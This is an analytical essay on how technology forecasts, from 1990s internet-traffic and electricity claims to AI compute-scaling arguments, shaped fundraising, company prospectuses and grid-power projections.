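In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1999), Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs checked the claim against what data they could find. They reported that traffic roughly doubled each year in the early 1990s, grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, and returned to doubling each year in 1997. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about twelvefold a year, so the claim was close to the truth for 1995 and 1996. But that burst had ended more than a year before the Commerce Department published the figure.

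| Years from the start | Traffic if it doubles every 100 days | Traffic if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 160 times | 4 times |
| 3 | 2,000 times | 8 times |
| 4 | 25,000 times | 16 times |

An error this large should have been easy to notice, but outsiders had little data to check it against. CAIDA, an internet measurement group, told an audience in 2001 that there had been no real traffic data since 1995, when the publicly funded US backbone closed. Carriers knew their own traffic but had a stake in the market's expectations. Even growth as fast as they hoped would not have guaranteed a profit. For example, if a carrier's traffic grew tenfold each year while its revenue only doubled, its revenue per unit of traffic would fall by 80% a year, and its cost per unit would have to fall about as quickly.

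Another contributor to the *off-topic* thread had seen traffic double every nine to fourteen months at large carriers. He thought a short burst of faster growth was plausible between 1996 and 1998, because carriers were relieving congestion by moving to faster links after a long delay. If so, new capacity did increase traffic for a while, by meeting demand that the old links had held back. More cable could not have the same effect once the congestion had gone.

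The figure could affect investment by shaping expectations inside the carriers. Perry (2010), in *off-topic*, pointed out that such a statistic leads senior managers and investors to expect that new equipment will soon need replacing, whether the true doubling period is 100 days or 200. Coffman and Odlyzko, in *Growth of the Internet*, attribute the surge in telecoms investment to fast growth in traffic and a popular belief that it was growing even faster. They say the crash of 2000 came when investors realised that the capacity already built or under construction greatly exceeded traffic. They do not separate the effects of the two causes, and a network whose traffic doubled every year would have needed a lot of new fibre-optic cable anyway.

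In terms of the linear model, spending responded strongly to the traffic forecast, but traffic responded only weakly to the spending. In 1999 the forecasters would have looked right to anyone who counted kilometres of cable, because the input claim had helped to bring about the spending on it. The payoff claim, that customers would fill the cable in time to pay for it, turned out to be wrong.

### Half of the electricity grid

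In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published an article in Forbes under the headline "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces its opening, in which a lump of coal burns for every book ordered online. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* quotes their calculation. Huber and Mills assumed at least 100 million devices on the internet, each using hundreds to thousands of kilowatt-hours a year, and arrived at 290 billion kilowatt-hours, or 8% of US demand. Other computers and chip manufacturing brought the total to 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade.

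Dividing the total by the number of devices gives 2,900 kilowatt-hours a year each, or a constant draw of about 330 watts. The whole estimate depends on that average. The projected growth was less extreme, since a share growing about 14% a year rises from 13% to 50% in ten years. The same growth from a starting share of 2% would have led to only about 8%.

Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that all US office equipment, whether or not it was online, used roughly 2% of US electricity. Their project page, *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, adds that electricity use by equipment in commercial buildings came within 15% of their 1995 prediction. People were leaving more computers and printers on at night than they had expected. Berkeley Lab (2001) cautions that Mills had tried to isolate the internet's share, so the two studies do not cover the same machines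 and the gap between his 8% and Koomey's 2% does not exactly measure the error. It also says that Mills's longer report expected the rise to half of all electricity to take two decades, whereas the Forbes article said one.

Mills wrote that longer report, *The Internet Begins with Coal*, for the Greening Earth Society. The energy institute RMI, which Lovins co-founded, notes in its introduction to Mills and Lovins that an association of coal-based power suppliers funded the society and that the report argued for more coal-fired electricity. Mills also testified before Congress, and Koomey finished a point-by-point rebuttal of his testimony in August 2000. In his preface to Koomey's *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again*, Joe Romm, another critic, recalls testifying to a Senate committee. Koomey's *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die* argues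 that many important people were misled. Koomey was a party to the dispute, but the hearings confirm that lawmakers heard the forecast. Evidence is lacking that anyone built a power station because of it.

Some writers have defended Mills. Lewis (2009), in *Mark Mills*, presented him as vindicated. Bryce, in *Dig More Coal. The iPad is Coming*, restated the forecast as a belief that electronic devices would greatly increase demand for electricity, a much looser claim than the original forecast of half the grid. By 2010, data centres used about 2% of US electricity. In 2026, amid new and very large forecasts for data centres, NASEO, the association of state energy officials, cited that figure alongside the Forbes forecast as a reminder of past errors.

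Belief in the electricity forecast could do little to fulfil it. A utility could have built power stations for the predicted load, but idle power stations would not have made office computers use more electricity. By contrast, the readers of Moore's law were the companies that designed the chips, so they could help make it come true.

### The argument that bubbles coordinate investment

In *Boom*, a book about technological stagnation, the investors Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber (2024) argue that overconfidence can be useful. They blame the stagnation on a general aversion to risk and regard bubbles as one of the strongest remedies. A new technology may need money from many groups long before it can earn a profit, and each group has reason to wait for the others. A shared and exciting vision gets them to invest at the same time. Early investment then makes the vision more believable, which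 attracts more investment.

Palacio-Vera's trackers do what they expect others to do. The argument also allows for losses. As *Are We Under-Bubbled?* in The New Atlantis summarises it, a few very large successes more than pay for the collapses.

The book's examples include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, Moore's law and Bitcoin, according to its publisher, Stripe Press. A favourable reviewer in Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Bubble* concedes that several of these do not look like bubbles in the ordinary sense. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) is more critical, finding the thesis somewhat true, partly because Hobart and Huber redefine "bubble" in ways that help to make it true. In ordinary usage, investors in a bubble pay more for an asset than all its future profits will be worth, but the Manhattan Project had no shareholders who could do this.

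Moore's law supports the part of the argument about shared visions. Equipment makers, chip designers and software companies had to invest years ahead in products that were useless without one another, and Moore's law provided a common schedule that helped them do it. But the industry did not need a bubble for this, because it had paying customers for decades. When manufacturers built too much, prices fell until demand caught up.

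The telecoms boom was a bubble, and investors lost heavily, but A Wealth of Common Sense's *Do We Need More Bubbles?* (2024) argues that the surplus capacity became so cheap that the surviving companies could build the modern internet on it. Coffman and Odlyzko likewise expected supply and demand to come roughly into balance within a few years if traffic went on doubling. However, the bubble deserves credit only for what it added beyond what carriers would have built if they had accurately forecast that traffic would double every year rather than every 100 days. They would still have laid a lot of cable, probably later and with fewer bankruptcies.

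A shared forecast also affects competitors differently from companies that supply each other. It helped chip designers and equipment makers coordinate their plans, but it leads rival carriers to duplicate one another's networks when they all prepare for the same traffic. The surplus is useful later only if it lasts. A cable could sit unused for several years and still serve customers, whereas a computer chip loses much of its value when the next generation offers twice as many transistors.

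The electricity forecast counts against the idea that a widely shared vision is useful in itself. If utilities had coordinated around it, they would have built power stations for demand that did not appear, and their customers might have paid for them. As far as anyone has shown, the forecast did little damage of that kind, because it seems to have led to more argument than construction.

Hobart and Huber could reply that nobody can tell in advance which visions will succeed, so a society has to tolerate the failures. That relies heavily on officials staying sceptical when investors are not. Odlyzko later argued, in *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (2010), that the authorities have often been among the most gullible and have cheered bubbles on. The Commerce Department's use of the 100-day figure fits that description.

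### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

Three cases are too few to give a success rate, and they are not a representative sample. People remember them because Moore's law did very well and the other two forecasts did very badly. Forecasts that were moderately wrong and attracted moderate investment rarely become examples. Testing whether the gains from successes outweigh the losses from collapses would require a list of all the technological visions that attracted investment, drawn up before anyone knew the results.

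Moore's own files contain some forgotten forecasts from a 1964 conference. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the industry would produce 750 million logic gates a year in about a decade. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single silicon wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that 3,000 wafers, costing $30,000 in all, would meet world demand for a year. Moore thought Haggerty perceptive and Knowles ridiculous. Knowles turned out to be right, Hogan was close after adjusting for inflation and wafer size, and Haggerty's figure was far too low. An investor who trusted Moore, the best-informed person there, would have relied on the least accurate of the three forecasts.

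In his 1975 talk, Moore also extrapolated wafer size, and a colleague later worked out that the trend implied wafers 57 inches across by 2000. The industry was using wafers of about 12 inches when Moore told the story. Moore had used the same method that produced his law, but hardly anyone who defends extrapolating straight lines on a graph mentions the wafer example.

A trend that matches its forecast does not prove that people were coordinating, either. Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium describes a curve that correctly predicted Sputnik's launch in 1957, although the Soviet programme was secret and dozens of teams were working separately. Kelly asks whether such curves are self-fulfilling or reveal something inherent in the technology. We cannot tell from the chip industry, because there was no second chip industry without Moore's law to compare it with.

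People may also judge a precedent differently at different times. The fibre networks looked like waste in 2001 and like useful infrastructure some years later. People inside a boom have less evidence to judge by. *Introduction for Bubbles and Crashes* gives the example of eToys, an online toy shop whose head, Toby Lenk, insisted that it was right to gain market share first and worry about the rest later. Whether its shares were overpriced depended on all its future profits, so nobody could prove him wrong while the company was growing.

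## Company documents: the forecasts as an argument for raising money

AI companies have had to explain to donors, investors and partners why they need so much compute, and lawsuits, leaks and a stock market listing have made some of those explanations public. These documents can prove that someone made the argument for scale, and sometimes a reply proves that it persuaded the reader. Even a complete archive would not give a value for the feedback strength b, because we would still not know what the reader would have done without the argument. The dates can still rule out some causes, since a forecast cannot have caused an earlier decision.

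### Emails and a chart, 2017 to 2019

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit with announced pledges of $1 billion. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it in early 2024, and the company answered by publishing some of its old correspondence with him. According to OpenAI's accompanying statement, its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would require vast amounts of compute. They concluded they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise as a non-profit.

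Musk agreed about the sum and proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which could pay the bills. The other founders refused, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote to them that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He did not provide the money himself, so someone who accepted the input claim would not necessarily pay without control of the company.

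OpenAI chose these emails to help its defence, because they suggest that Musk knew it would have to find large investors. They are still good evidence of what he believed, since he wrote them years before the lawsuit. They also show that OpenAI's leaders had privately decided they needed billions before the company published any chart of compute.

That chart appeared in May 2018 in *AI and Compute*, a post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI. They estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems since 2012 and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, an increase of about 300,000 times. Doubling every two years would have produced only about a sevenfold increase over the same period. They thought the trend might well continue in the short term and urged readers to prepare for much more capable systems.

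The post was written for researchers and policymakers and contained no appeal for investment, but the trend it described could continue only if somebody spent very large sums. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing about 11.5-fold a year. At the time, the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars. If computing per dollar improved by 35% a year, as Aschenbrenner later assumed, staying on the trend would have meant replacing a $5 million cluster in 2018 with one costing about $3 billion in 2021.

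Microsoft paid first, investing $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, four months after OpenAI created a profit-making arm with a cap on investors' returns. That June, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had emailed Satya Nadella, its chief executive, and Bill Gates to say he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training large models. Microsoft's engineers had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, a Google language model, largely because their computing infrastructure was inadequate. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted the deal. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

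Few other documents in this history show an argument reaching the person who approved the money. Scott's argument was about a rival's existing systems, and the public version of his email, which is heavily redacted, does not rely on extrapolating a trend. Microsoft would have had this reason to invest even if *AI and Compute* had never appeared. The emails therefore suggest that competition was the cause, though Microsoft's executives may have taken Google's lead so seriously because they already expected larger AI systems to keep performing better.

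### Hao's argument that OpenAI set its own pace

The journalist Karen Hao interprets these events more critically in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI that draws on interviews with many current and former employees. She compares the trend in the 2018 post, which the book calls "OpenAI's Law", to Moore's law. In her view, both describe a pace that a company set for itself and then worked to keep.

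The strongest form of this argument holds even if everyone read the data correctly. OpenAI's leaders wanted to build AGI first. They saw how fast compute was growing at the leading laboratories and inferred that anyone who fell behind would lose. Keeping up cost more than donors would give, so they created the for-profit arm and took investment from Microsoft. That money helped to pay for GPT-3 and then ChatGPT, whose success led rivals to adopt the same method. Compute kept rising, and the rise came to look like a natural property of the technology.

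Meanwhile, researchers with other ideas got less money and fewer chips, so nobody learned how far those ideas could have gone. This is the hardest part of the argument to answer, because scaling laws compare large models with small ones of the same design. They don't show what companies would have achieved by spending the same billions on different methods. If another belief would have produced a different but equally successful industry, the belief in scaling was arbitrary in Biggs's sense.

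The history of the trend is evidence against part of this account. Many of the systems on the 2018 chart came from Google and universities, and the earliest were older than OpenAI, so OpenAI did not create the trend it measured. OpenAI also did not keep up the pace afterwards. *AI and Compute* included AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that Google's DeepMind described in October 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would have grown several hundredfold by May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3. But GPT-3 used only about twice the compute that the post had estimated for AlphaGo Zero.

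Wanting to stay on a trend line evidently did not give OpenAI the money to do so. Unlike the chip manufacturers that followed Moore's law, it had very few paying customers in 2020. Hao's argument better explains the direction AI development took than how OpenAI raised the money. OpenAI chose to put most of its resources into scale when other laboratories were less committed to it, and that choice influenced what its rivals did next.

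### Pitches and public statements, 2023 to early 2026

Amodei left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported on documents that Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI at the time, and estimated that training would take on the order of 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic also warned in its pitch deck that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

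The deck thus presented potential investors with an input claim, a conversion claim and a payoff claim. Anthropic raised $450 million that May. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in September, and Google up to $2 billion in October. According to Mint, Anthropic's 2023 revenue was $41 million. Amazon and Google together agreed to invest up to almost 150 times that amount, so existing sales cannot explain commitments of that size.

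Other motives could explain Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. Both companies sell cloud computing, and Anthropic was going to buy a lot of it. ChatGPT had shown a few months earlier that the public wanted chatbots, and neither company could be sure it would build the best one itself. Even so, this is the clearest case so far of large sums going to a company whose main asset was a plausible account of what it would do with more compute.

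Sam Altman made the case for continued investment to a general audience in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. He also wrote that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", and concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

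The third observation carries most of the argument, as a little algebra shows. Let R be the resources and k a constant:

intelligence = k × log R

On its own, this is a reason to stop spending at some point, because each equal gain costs ten times as much as the last. Now suppose that value rises exponentially with intelligence, at a rate c. The exponential cancels the logarithm:

value = e^(c × intelligence) = R^(ck)

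If ck is 0.5, ten times the spending creates about three times the value. If ck is 1.2, it creates about 16 times the value, and larger investments earn better returns than smaller ones. "Super-exponential" is a stronger claim, since value would eventually grow faster than any fixed power of R. Researchers have measured something close to the first formula, but for prediction error, not intelligence. Altman gave no measurement of the second formula, and the case for ever-larger investment depends on it.

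Two large deals had already been announced when he published. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on US data centres over four years. At the end of March OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, also a Stargate partner. The post may have reassured other investors, but it more likely justified these deals than caused them.

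In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2024, offered a reason why such arguments work. He said that companies liked scaling because it gave them a low-risk way to invest. Paying researchers to look for a new idea may produce nothing, whereas an executive who buys ten times as many chips can expect a measurably better model. In the linear model, this would raise r, the extra spending that follows from each extra dollar of expected spending, because managers approve predictable projects more readily.

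Sutskever had a stake in the question because he now runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that asks investors to back research instead of sheer scale. In the interview he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His remark still weakens the argument that the spending proves executives expect AGI, since some executives may simply have preferred an investment whose technical result they could predict.

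In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argued from the company's past results in a post that compared its computing capacity with its annualised revenue. Capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Revenue was roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. Friar added that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

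The two series track each other closely, but each has only three points, and the causation could run either way. More capacity lets a company serve more customers, and more customers help to pay for capacity. Investors' money could also have raised both. An investor most needs to check Friar's claim about what more compute would have done, but cannot do so with a table of past results.

### What Anthropic's prospectus claims

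Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. It filed a public version, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it twice in November before selling its shares. US law lets investors sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its figures for past revenue and signed contracts deserve more trust than those in a blog post or a leaked pitch deck. Its forecasts call for more caution, because Anthropic made them while trying to sell shares.

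The filing describes very large compute commitments, which are multi-year contracts for computing capacity that the buyer often has to pay for even if it goes unused. Published totals differ widely. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* attributes one total to Reuters, which had seen the confidential draft, and another to MarketWatch, which added up the individual deals because the public filing left the total blank. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports the company's own total from the first amendment to the filing, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports the figure from the second.

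| Total | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, 29 September | Expected spending over a decade, from the confidential draft |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch, 26 October | Firm commitments and possible spending under the deals in the public filing |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after 30 September |
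| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | Purchase commitments and leases, with payments running to 2045 |

The total rises by almost $400 billion in the six weeks between the first and last rows, but much of the difference probably comes from the last row's longer period and wider definition. Some of the obligations are new, since Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the filing of 26 October and the first amendment. The company's totals also exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion that, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements that do not fix an amount.

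The contracts also bind Anthropic to different degrees. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists their terms. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 and cannot leave unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract. It also owes Google a minimum amount regardless of use. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. According to Reuters, about 80% of the $518 billion either cannot be canceled by Anthropic or is owed regardless of use.

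The prospectus bases its claim about the payoff on the value of people's work. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company estimated the economic value knowledge workers produced worldwide in 2025. The estimate implied a market of about $40 trillion, though the company did not call this a sales forecast. That is about a third of the world's economic output, which the World Bank put at $118 trillion. The prospectus also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and suggests that this is probably too low.

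The $40 trillion figure measures all the work that AI might assist or replace. It is a poor guide to what Anthropic will earn because it leaves out how much of that work AI can do, what customers would pay for it and how much of the payment would go to competitors. Anthropic's own revenue forecast for 2028 is more useful. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) gives it as $190 billion to $200 billion, which is about 0.5% of $40 trillion but almost three times the company's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

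The prospectus gives several reasons to expect that more compute will bring in this revenue. It states that customers already want more than Anthropic can supply, so capacity rather than demand limits its growth. It also says that new models drive usage and revenue, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, and that the company must keep releasing them in an overlapping sequence to stay competitive.

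Another reason is that AI may speed up its own progress. The amended filing warns that Anthropic may "imminently" reach the point where this speedup is dramatic, as defined in the company's safety policy. According to a close reading of the whole document in the newsletter thezvi, this is the core of the business plan. On that interpretation, Anthropic intends to use AI to improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

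This resembles the warning in the 2023 pitch deck that the leaders would soon be out of reach. By autumn 2026, however, the Observer contributor who wrote about the 2028 forecast said that cheaper, high-quality models arrive every month and that several of them do most business tasks equally well. The earlier deadline seems to have passed without shutting out competitors, which is a reason to treat the newer warning cautiously. The newer warning could still help raise money, because a company that fears permanent defeat will invest even when the expected profit is modest.

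In September, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He could believe this and still sign the contracts if he thought that slowing down alone would only let others take the lead, and thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Companies in that position are trackers in Palacio-Vera's sense, even if each would prefer that they all slow down.

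### Whether the money followed revenue

The main rival explanation for the investment is that investors saw customers paying. Anthropic's revenue strongly supports this explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's annualised revenue was $4 billion in July 2025 and that Anthropic expected it to pass $50 billion around the middle of 2026. Compute costs grew much more slowly than revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so compute costs fell from about 250% of revenue to 48%.

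| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure costs | Costs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | 200% |
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 160% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 55% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $9.8 billion | 58% |

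The last row follows from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which reports that compute costs over the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier. This row interrupts the trend, because compute's share of revenue rose by ten percentage points in one quarter and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million.

Anthropic blames the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute that it bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and on a $2 billion charge for matching donations. A company that pays extra for last-minute capacity has usually underestimated its needs, so the purchase is evidence against the overselling reading, at least for 2026. That evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic runs all its compute as one pool and does not disclose how much goes to customers and how much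 to research.

That division affects the company's claim that compute limits its growth. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, which was at most 27% of its compute bill and 15% of its revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. If customers were waiting for capacity, Anthropic could have moved some from research to serving them. It could reply that customers come for the newest model, so less research now would mean less revenue later. If so, most of the compute depended on a forecast about future models rather than on orders from existing customers.

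Anthropic bought this compute before it had the revenue that later justified the purchases. The company attributes its improvement in revenue per dollar of compute partly to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The capacity it used in the second quarter of 2026 therefore came largely from decisions made between late 2024 and the middle of 2025, when it was spending about two dollars on compute for each dollar of revenue. Sales then grew faster than it had planned for, so the cost of compute fell relative to sales.

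Anthropic's ratio also weakens the case in OpenAI's January post. OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt stayed nearly constant for three years, which might suggest that each new gigawatt brings in a fixed amount of money. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose fivefold in fifteen months, then fell by about a sixth over the next three months. The measures differ because OpenAI reported power and Anthropic reported cost, but an investor could not safely use either to predict sales from compute.

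The newer contracts are the same kind of bet, but much larger. Observer reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, which roughly equals Anthropic's present revenue of about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. According to Mint, about half of the total falls due by the end of 2030, so payments after the first year would average about $117 billion a year until then. If revenue stopped growing now, these payments would exceed it by about 70%. If revenue reached the forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, they would take about 60% of it, close to the share that compute took in the third quarter of 2026.

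Anthropic has therefore signed contracts that fit its own forecast and would be very hard to pay for if its revenue stayed at the current level. In that sense, a forecast clearly drives its spending. But that forecast is private, so the contracts are evidence of a high r but not evidence about w, the weight that people give to published forecasts.

Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic will earn the revenue it projects. The Observer contributor, who works with large businesses, finds the final figure realistic but doubts the timing, because many of those businesses still use AI only for basic tasks. thezvi calls the projections modest in many ways and quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who sees no chance that Anthropic will meet them. Revenue growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. A year of growth at the slower rate would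 still multiply revenue more than fourfold.

Some existing revenue also comes from within the AI boom. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint notes that these probably include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. Those developers' payments are real income, but they depend on investors continuing to fund AI developers.

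Of the $141.1 billion Anthropic had raised since its founding, probably around three quarters arrived in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was already growing very quickly. This estimate is based on its cash and short-term investments, which rose from $20.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $131.7 billion at the end of June 2026. Only about $3.9 billion of that increase came from operations.

The earlier rounds were small by comparison, but the company would have had no revenue without them. In 2023 investors had little to base a decision on except the founders' reputation, the performance of early models and the argument that larger models would be worth much more. If that argument changed their decision, it helped create the company whose sales persuaded later investors. A forecast could therefore have a large effect on the outcome while directly accounting for only a few percent of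 the money.

Anthropic had also used up very little of the $141.1 billion it raised. Its holdings in June were only $9.4 billion lower, so customers had paid for most of its compute up to then. The unused money makes the company's promises more credible, since a supplier will more readily build a data centre for a tenant that holds $130 billion.

In November 2026 Anthropic used its prospectus to raise more. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the share sale brought in $81.3 billion, some of which went to existing shareholders, and that companies including its suppliers Nvidia, Broadcom and Alphabet bought another $26 billion of shares privately. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* calls the sale a record. The sale price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or 16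 times its annualised revenue, which is reasonable only if revenue keeps growing fast.

Buyers received the $40 trillion estimate, the warning about accelerating research and the sales figures in one document, so it is unclear from the sale which of them influenced buyers most. A company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue and twelvefold annual growth would have attracted a great deal of money even without an estimate of its market, though it might have had to accept a lower price.

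## Government and grid records: the forecasts as an argument for power and public support

An AI company can raise money from any investor who believes its forecast, but it needs approval from utilities and regulators to connect a large data centre to the grid. Forecasters have therefore translated the growth of compute into gigawatts of electricity demand. Companies and officials have used the results to argue for faster permits, federal land, tax credits and more power stations. People who share the grid with data centres also saw these figures, and some responded by trying to stop construction.

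### From chip growth to gigawatts

In January 2025, RAND, a US policy research institute, published a widely quoted extrapolation of AI's power needs. Its newsletter *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) put the needs of AI data centres at 68 gigawatts (GW) by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. RAND assumed that the supply of AI chips would keep growing exponentially. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, which reproduces the key findings, reports that RAND suggested simpler permits could help and warned that companies might otherwise build abroad.

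The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, worked through a similar calculation with the research group Epoch AI. In EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), they started from the computing capacity of all installed Nvidia chips, which was growing 2.3-fold a year. New chips do more work for the same electricity, and EPRI put that gain at 1.4-fold a year. Power therefore grows by the ratio of the two:

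2.3 / 1.4 ≈ 1.64

EPRI estimated that AI data centres worldwide could draw about 10 GW in 2025. Five years of growth at 64% a year multiplies that by about 12:

10 GW × 1.64⁵ ≈ 120 GW

EPRI assumed that half of this would be in the United States, which gives 60 GW. The table applies the same formula to other rates.

| Yearly growth in installed compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in power | AI power worldwide in 2030 |
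|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | none | 10 GW |
| 2.0-fold | 1.4-fold | 43% | 60 GW |
| 2.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 64% | 120 GW |
| 2.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 86% | 220 GW |
| 3.0-fold | 1.4-fold | 114% | 450 GW |
| 2.3-fold | 1.26-fold | 83% | 200 GW |
| 2.3-fold | 1.52-fold | 51% | 80 GW |

Compounding makes the result very sensitive to small changes. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, the result nearly doubles. The last two rows change only the efficiency gain, and both values come from the same group of researchers. Epoch AI found a gain of 26% a year across a broad set of chips and 40% for the leading AI chips. The 52% figure is the top of the range EPRI used for training hardware.

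A forecast depends on its starting point as much as on its growth rate. EPRI reports that RAND assumed growth of 70% a year, but EPRI calculates that this rate gives 140 GW, less than half of RAND's 327 GW. Most of the gap seems to come from different starting points. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecoms agency, ITU, draws on RAND for a figure of 21 GW in 2025, which would reach about 300 GW after five years of 70% growth.

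EPRI also projected demand from spending. Large technology companies were expected to invest $371 billion in AI data centres in 2025, enough to buy roughly 10 GW of capacity. EPRI calculated that AI would need about 100 GW by 2030 if that investment grew by 40% a year, and about 60 GW if it grew by 5%. It cautioned that none of these projections is robust evidence about the end of the decade.

A power forecast made this way is based on a spending forecast. The figure "100 GW by 2030" depends on the assumption that technology companies will keep raising their budgets by 40% a year, so a utility can't treat it as independent confirmation that the companies will spend the money.

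### Five gigawatts by 2028

Policymakers also wanted to know how much power a single site would need, because a data centre that draws several gigawatts may need its own power stations and transmission lines. EPRI estimated the growth in power for one training run by dividing the growth in training compute, 4.2-fold a year, by the expected gains in efficiency and by the growth in the length of training runs, since a longer run spreads the same work over more days. It projected that power would grow about 2.6-fold a year, from around 100 megawatts in early 2025 to 1–2 GW in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates a yearly doubling in power and projects that the largest cluster will need 9 GW in 2030.

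The figure usually cited in Washington was higher, and the date earlier. When President Biden signed an executive order on AI infrastructure on 14 January 2025, his technology adviser Tarun Chhabra told reporters that leading developers would want training data centres of up to 5 GW by around 2028 (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic cited the same size and year in July.

| Forecaster | Power for one training site in 2028 |
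|---|---|
| RAND, as reported by ITU | up to 1 GW |
| EPRI | 1–2 GW |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 2 GW "likely feasible" |
| White House adviser, in Fortune | up to 5 GW |
| Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) | 5 GW |

The figures used to argue for policy were two and a half to five times as high as the researchers' extrapolations. The comparison is not exact, because a company may build a data centre larger than any one training run requires.

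The larger figure seems to have come from the companies. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had pitched 5 GW data centres to the White House. Anthropic cited an October 2024 article by the law firm DLA Piper that described leading developers' expectations, and added that its own projections agreed. An adviser who repeats the companies' figure gives it more authority without adding evidence, though the companies may well have been right about their own plans, which they knew better than anyone.

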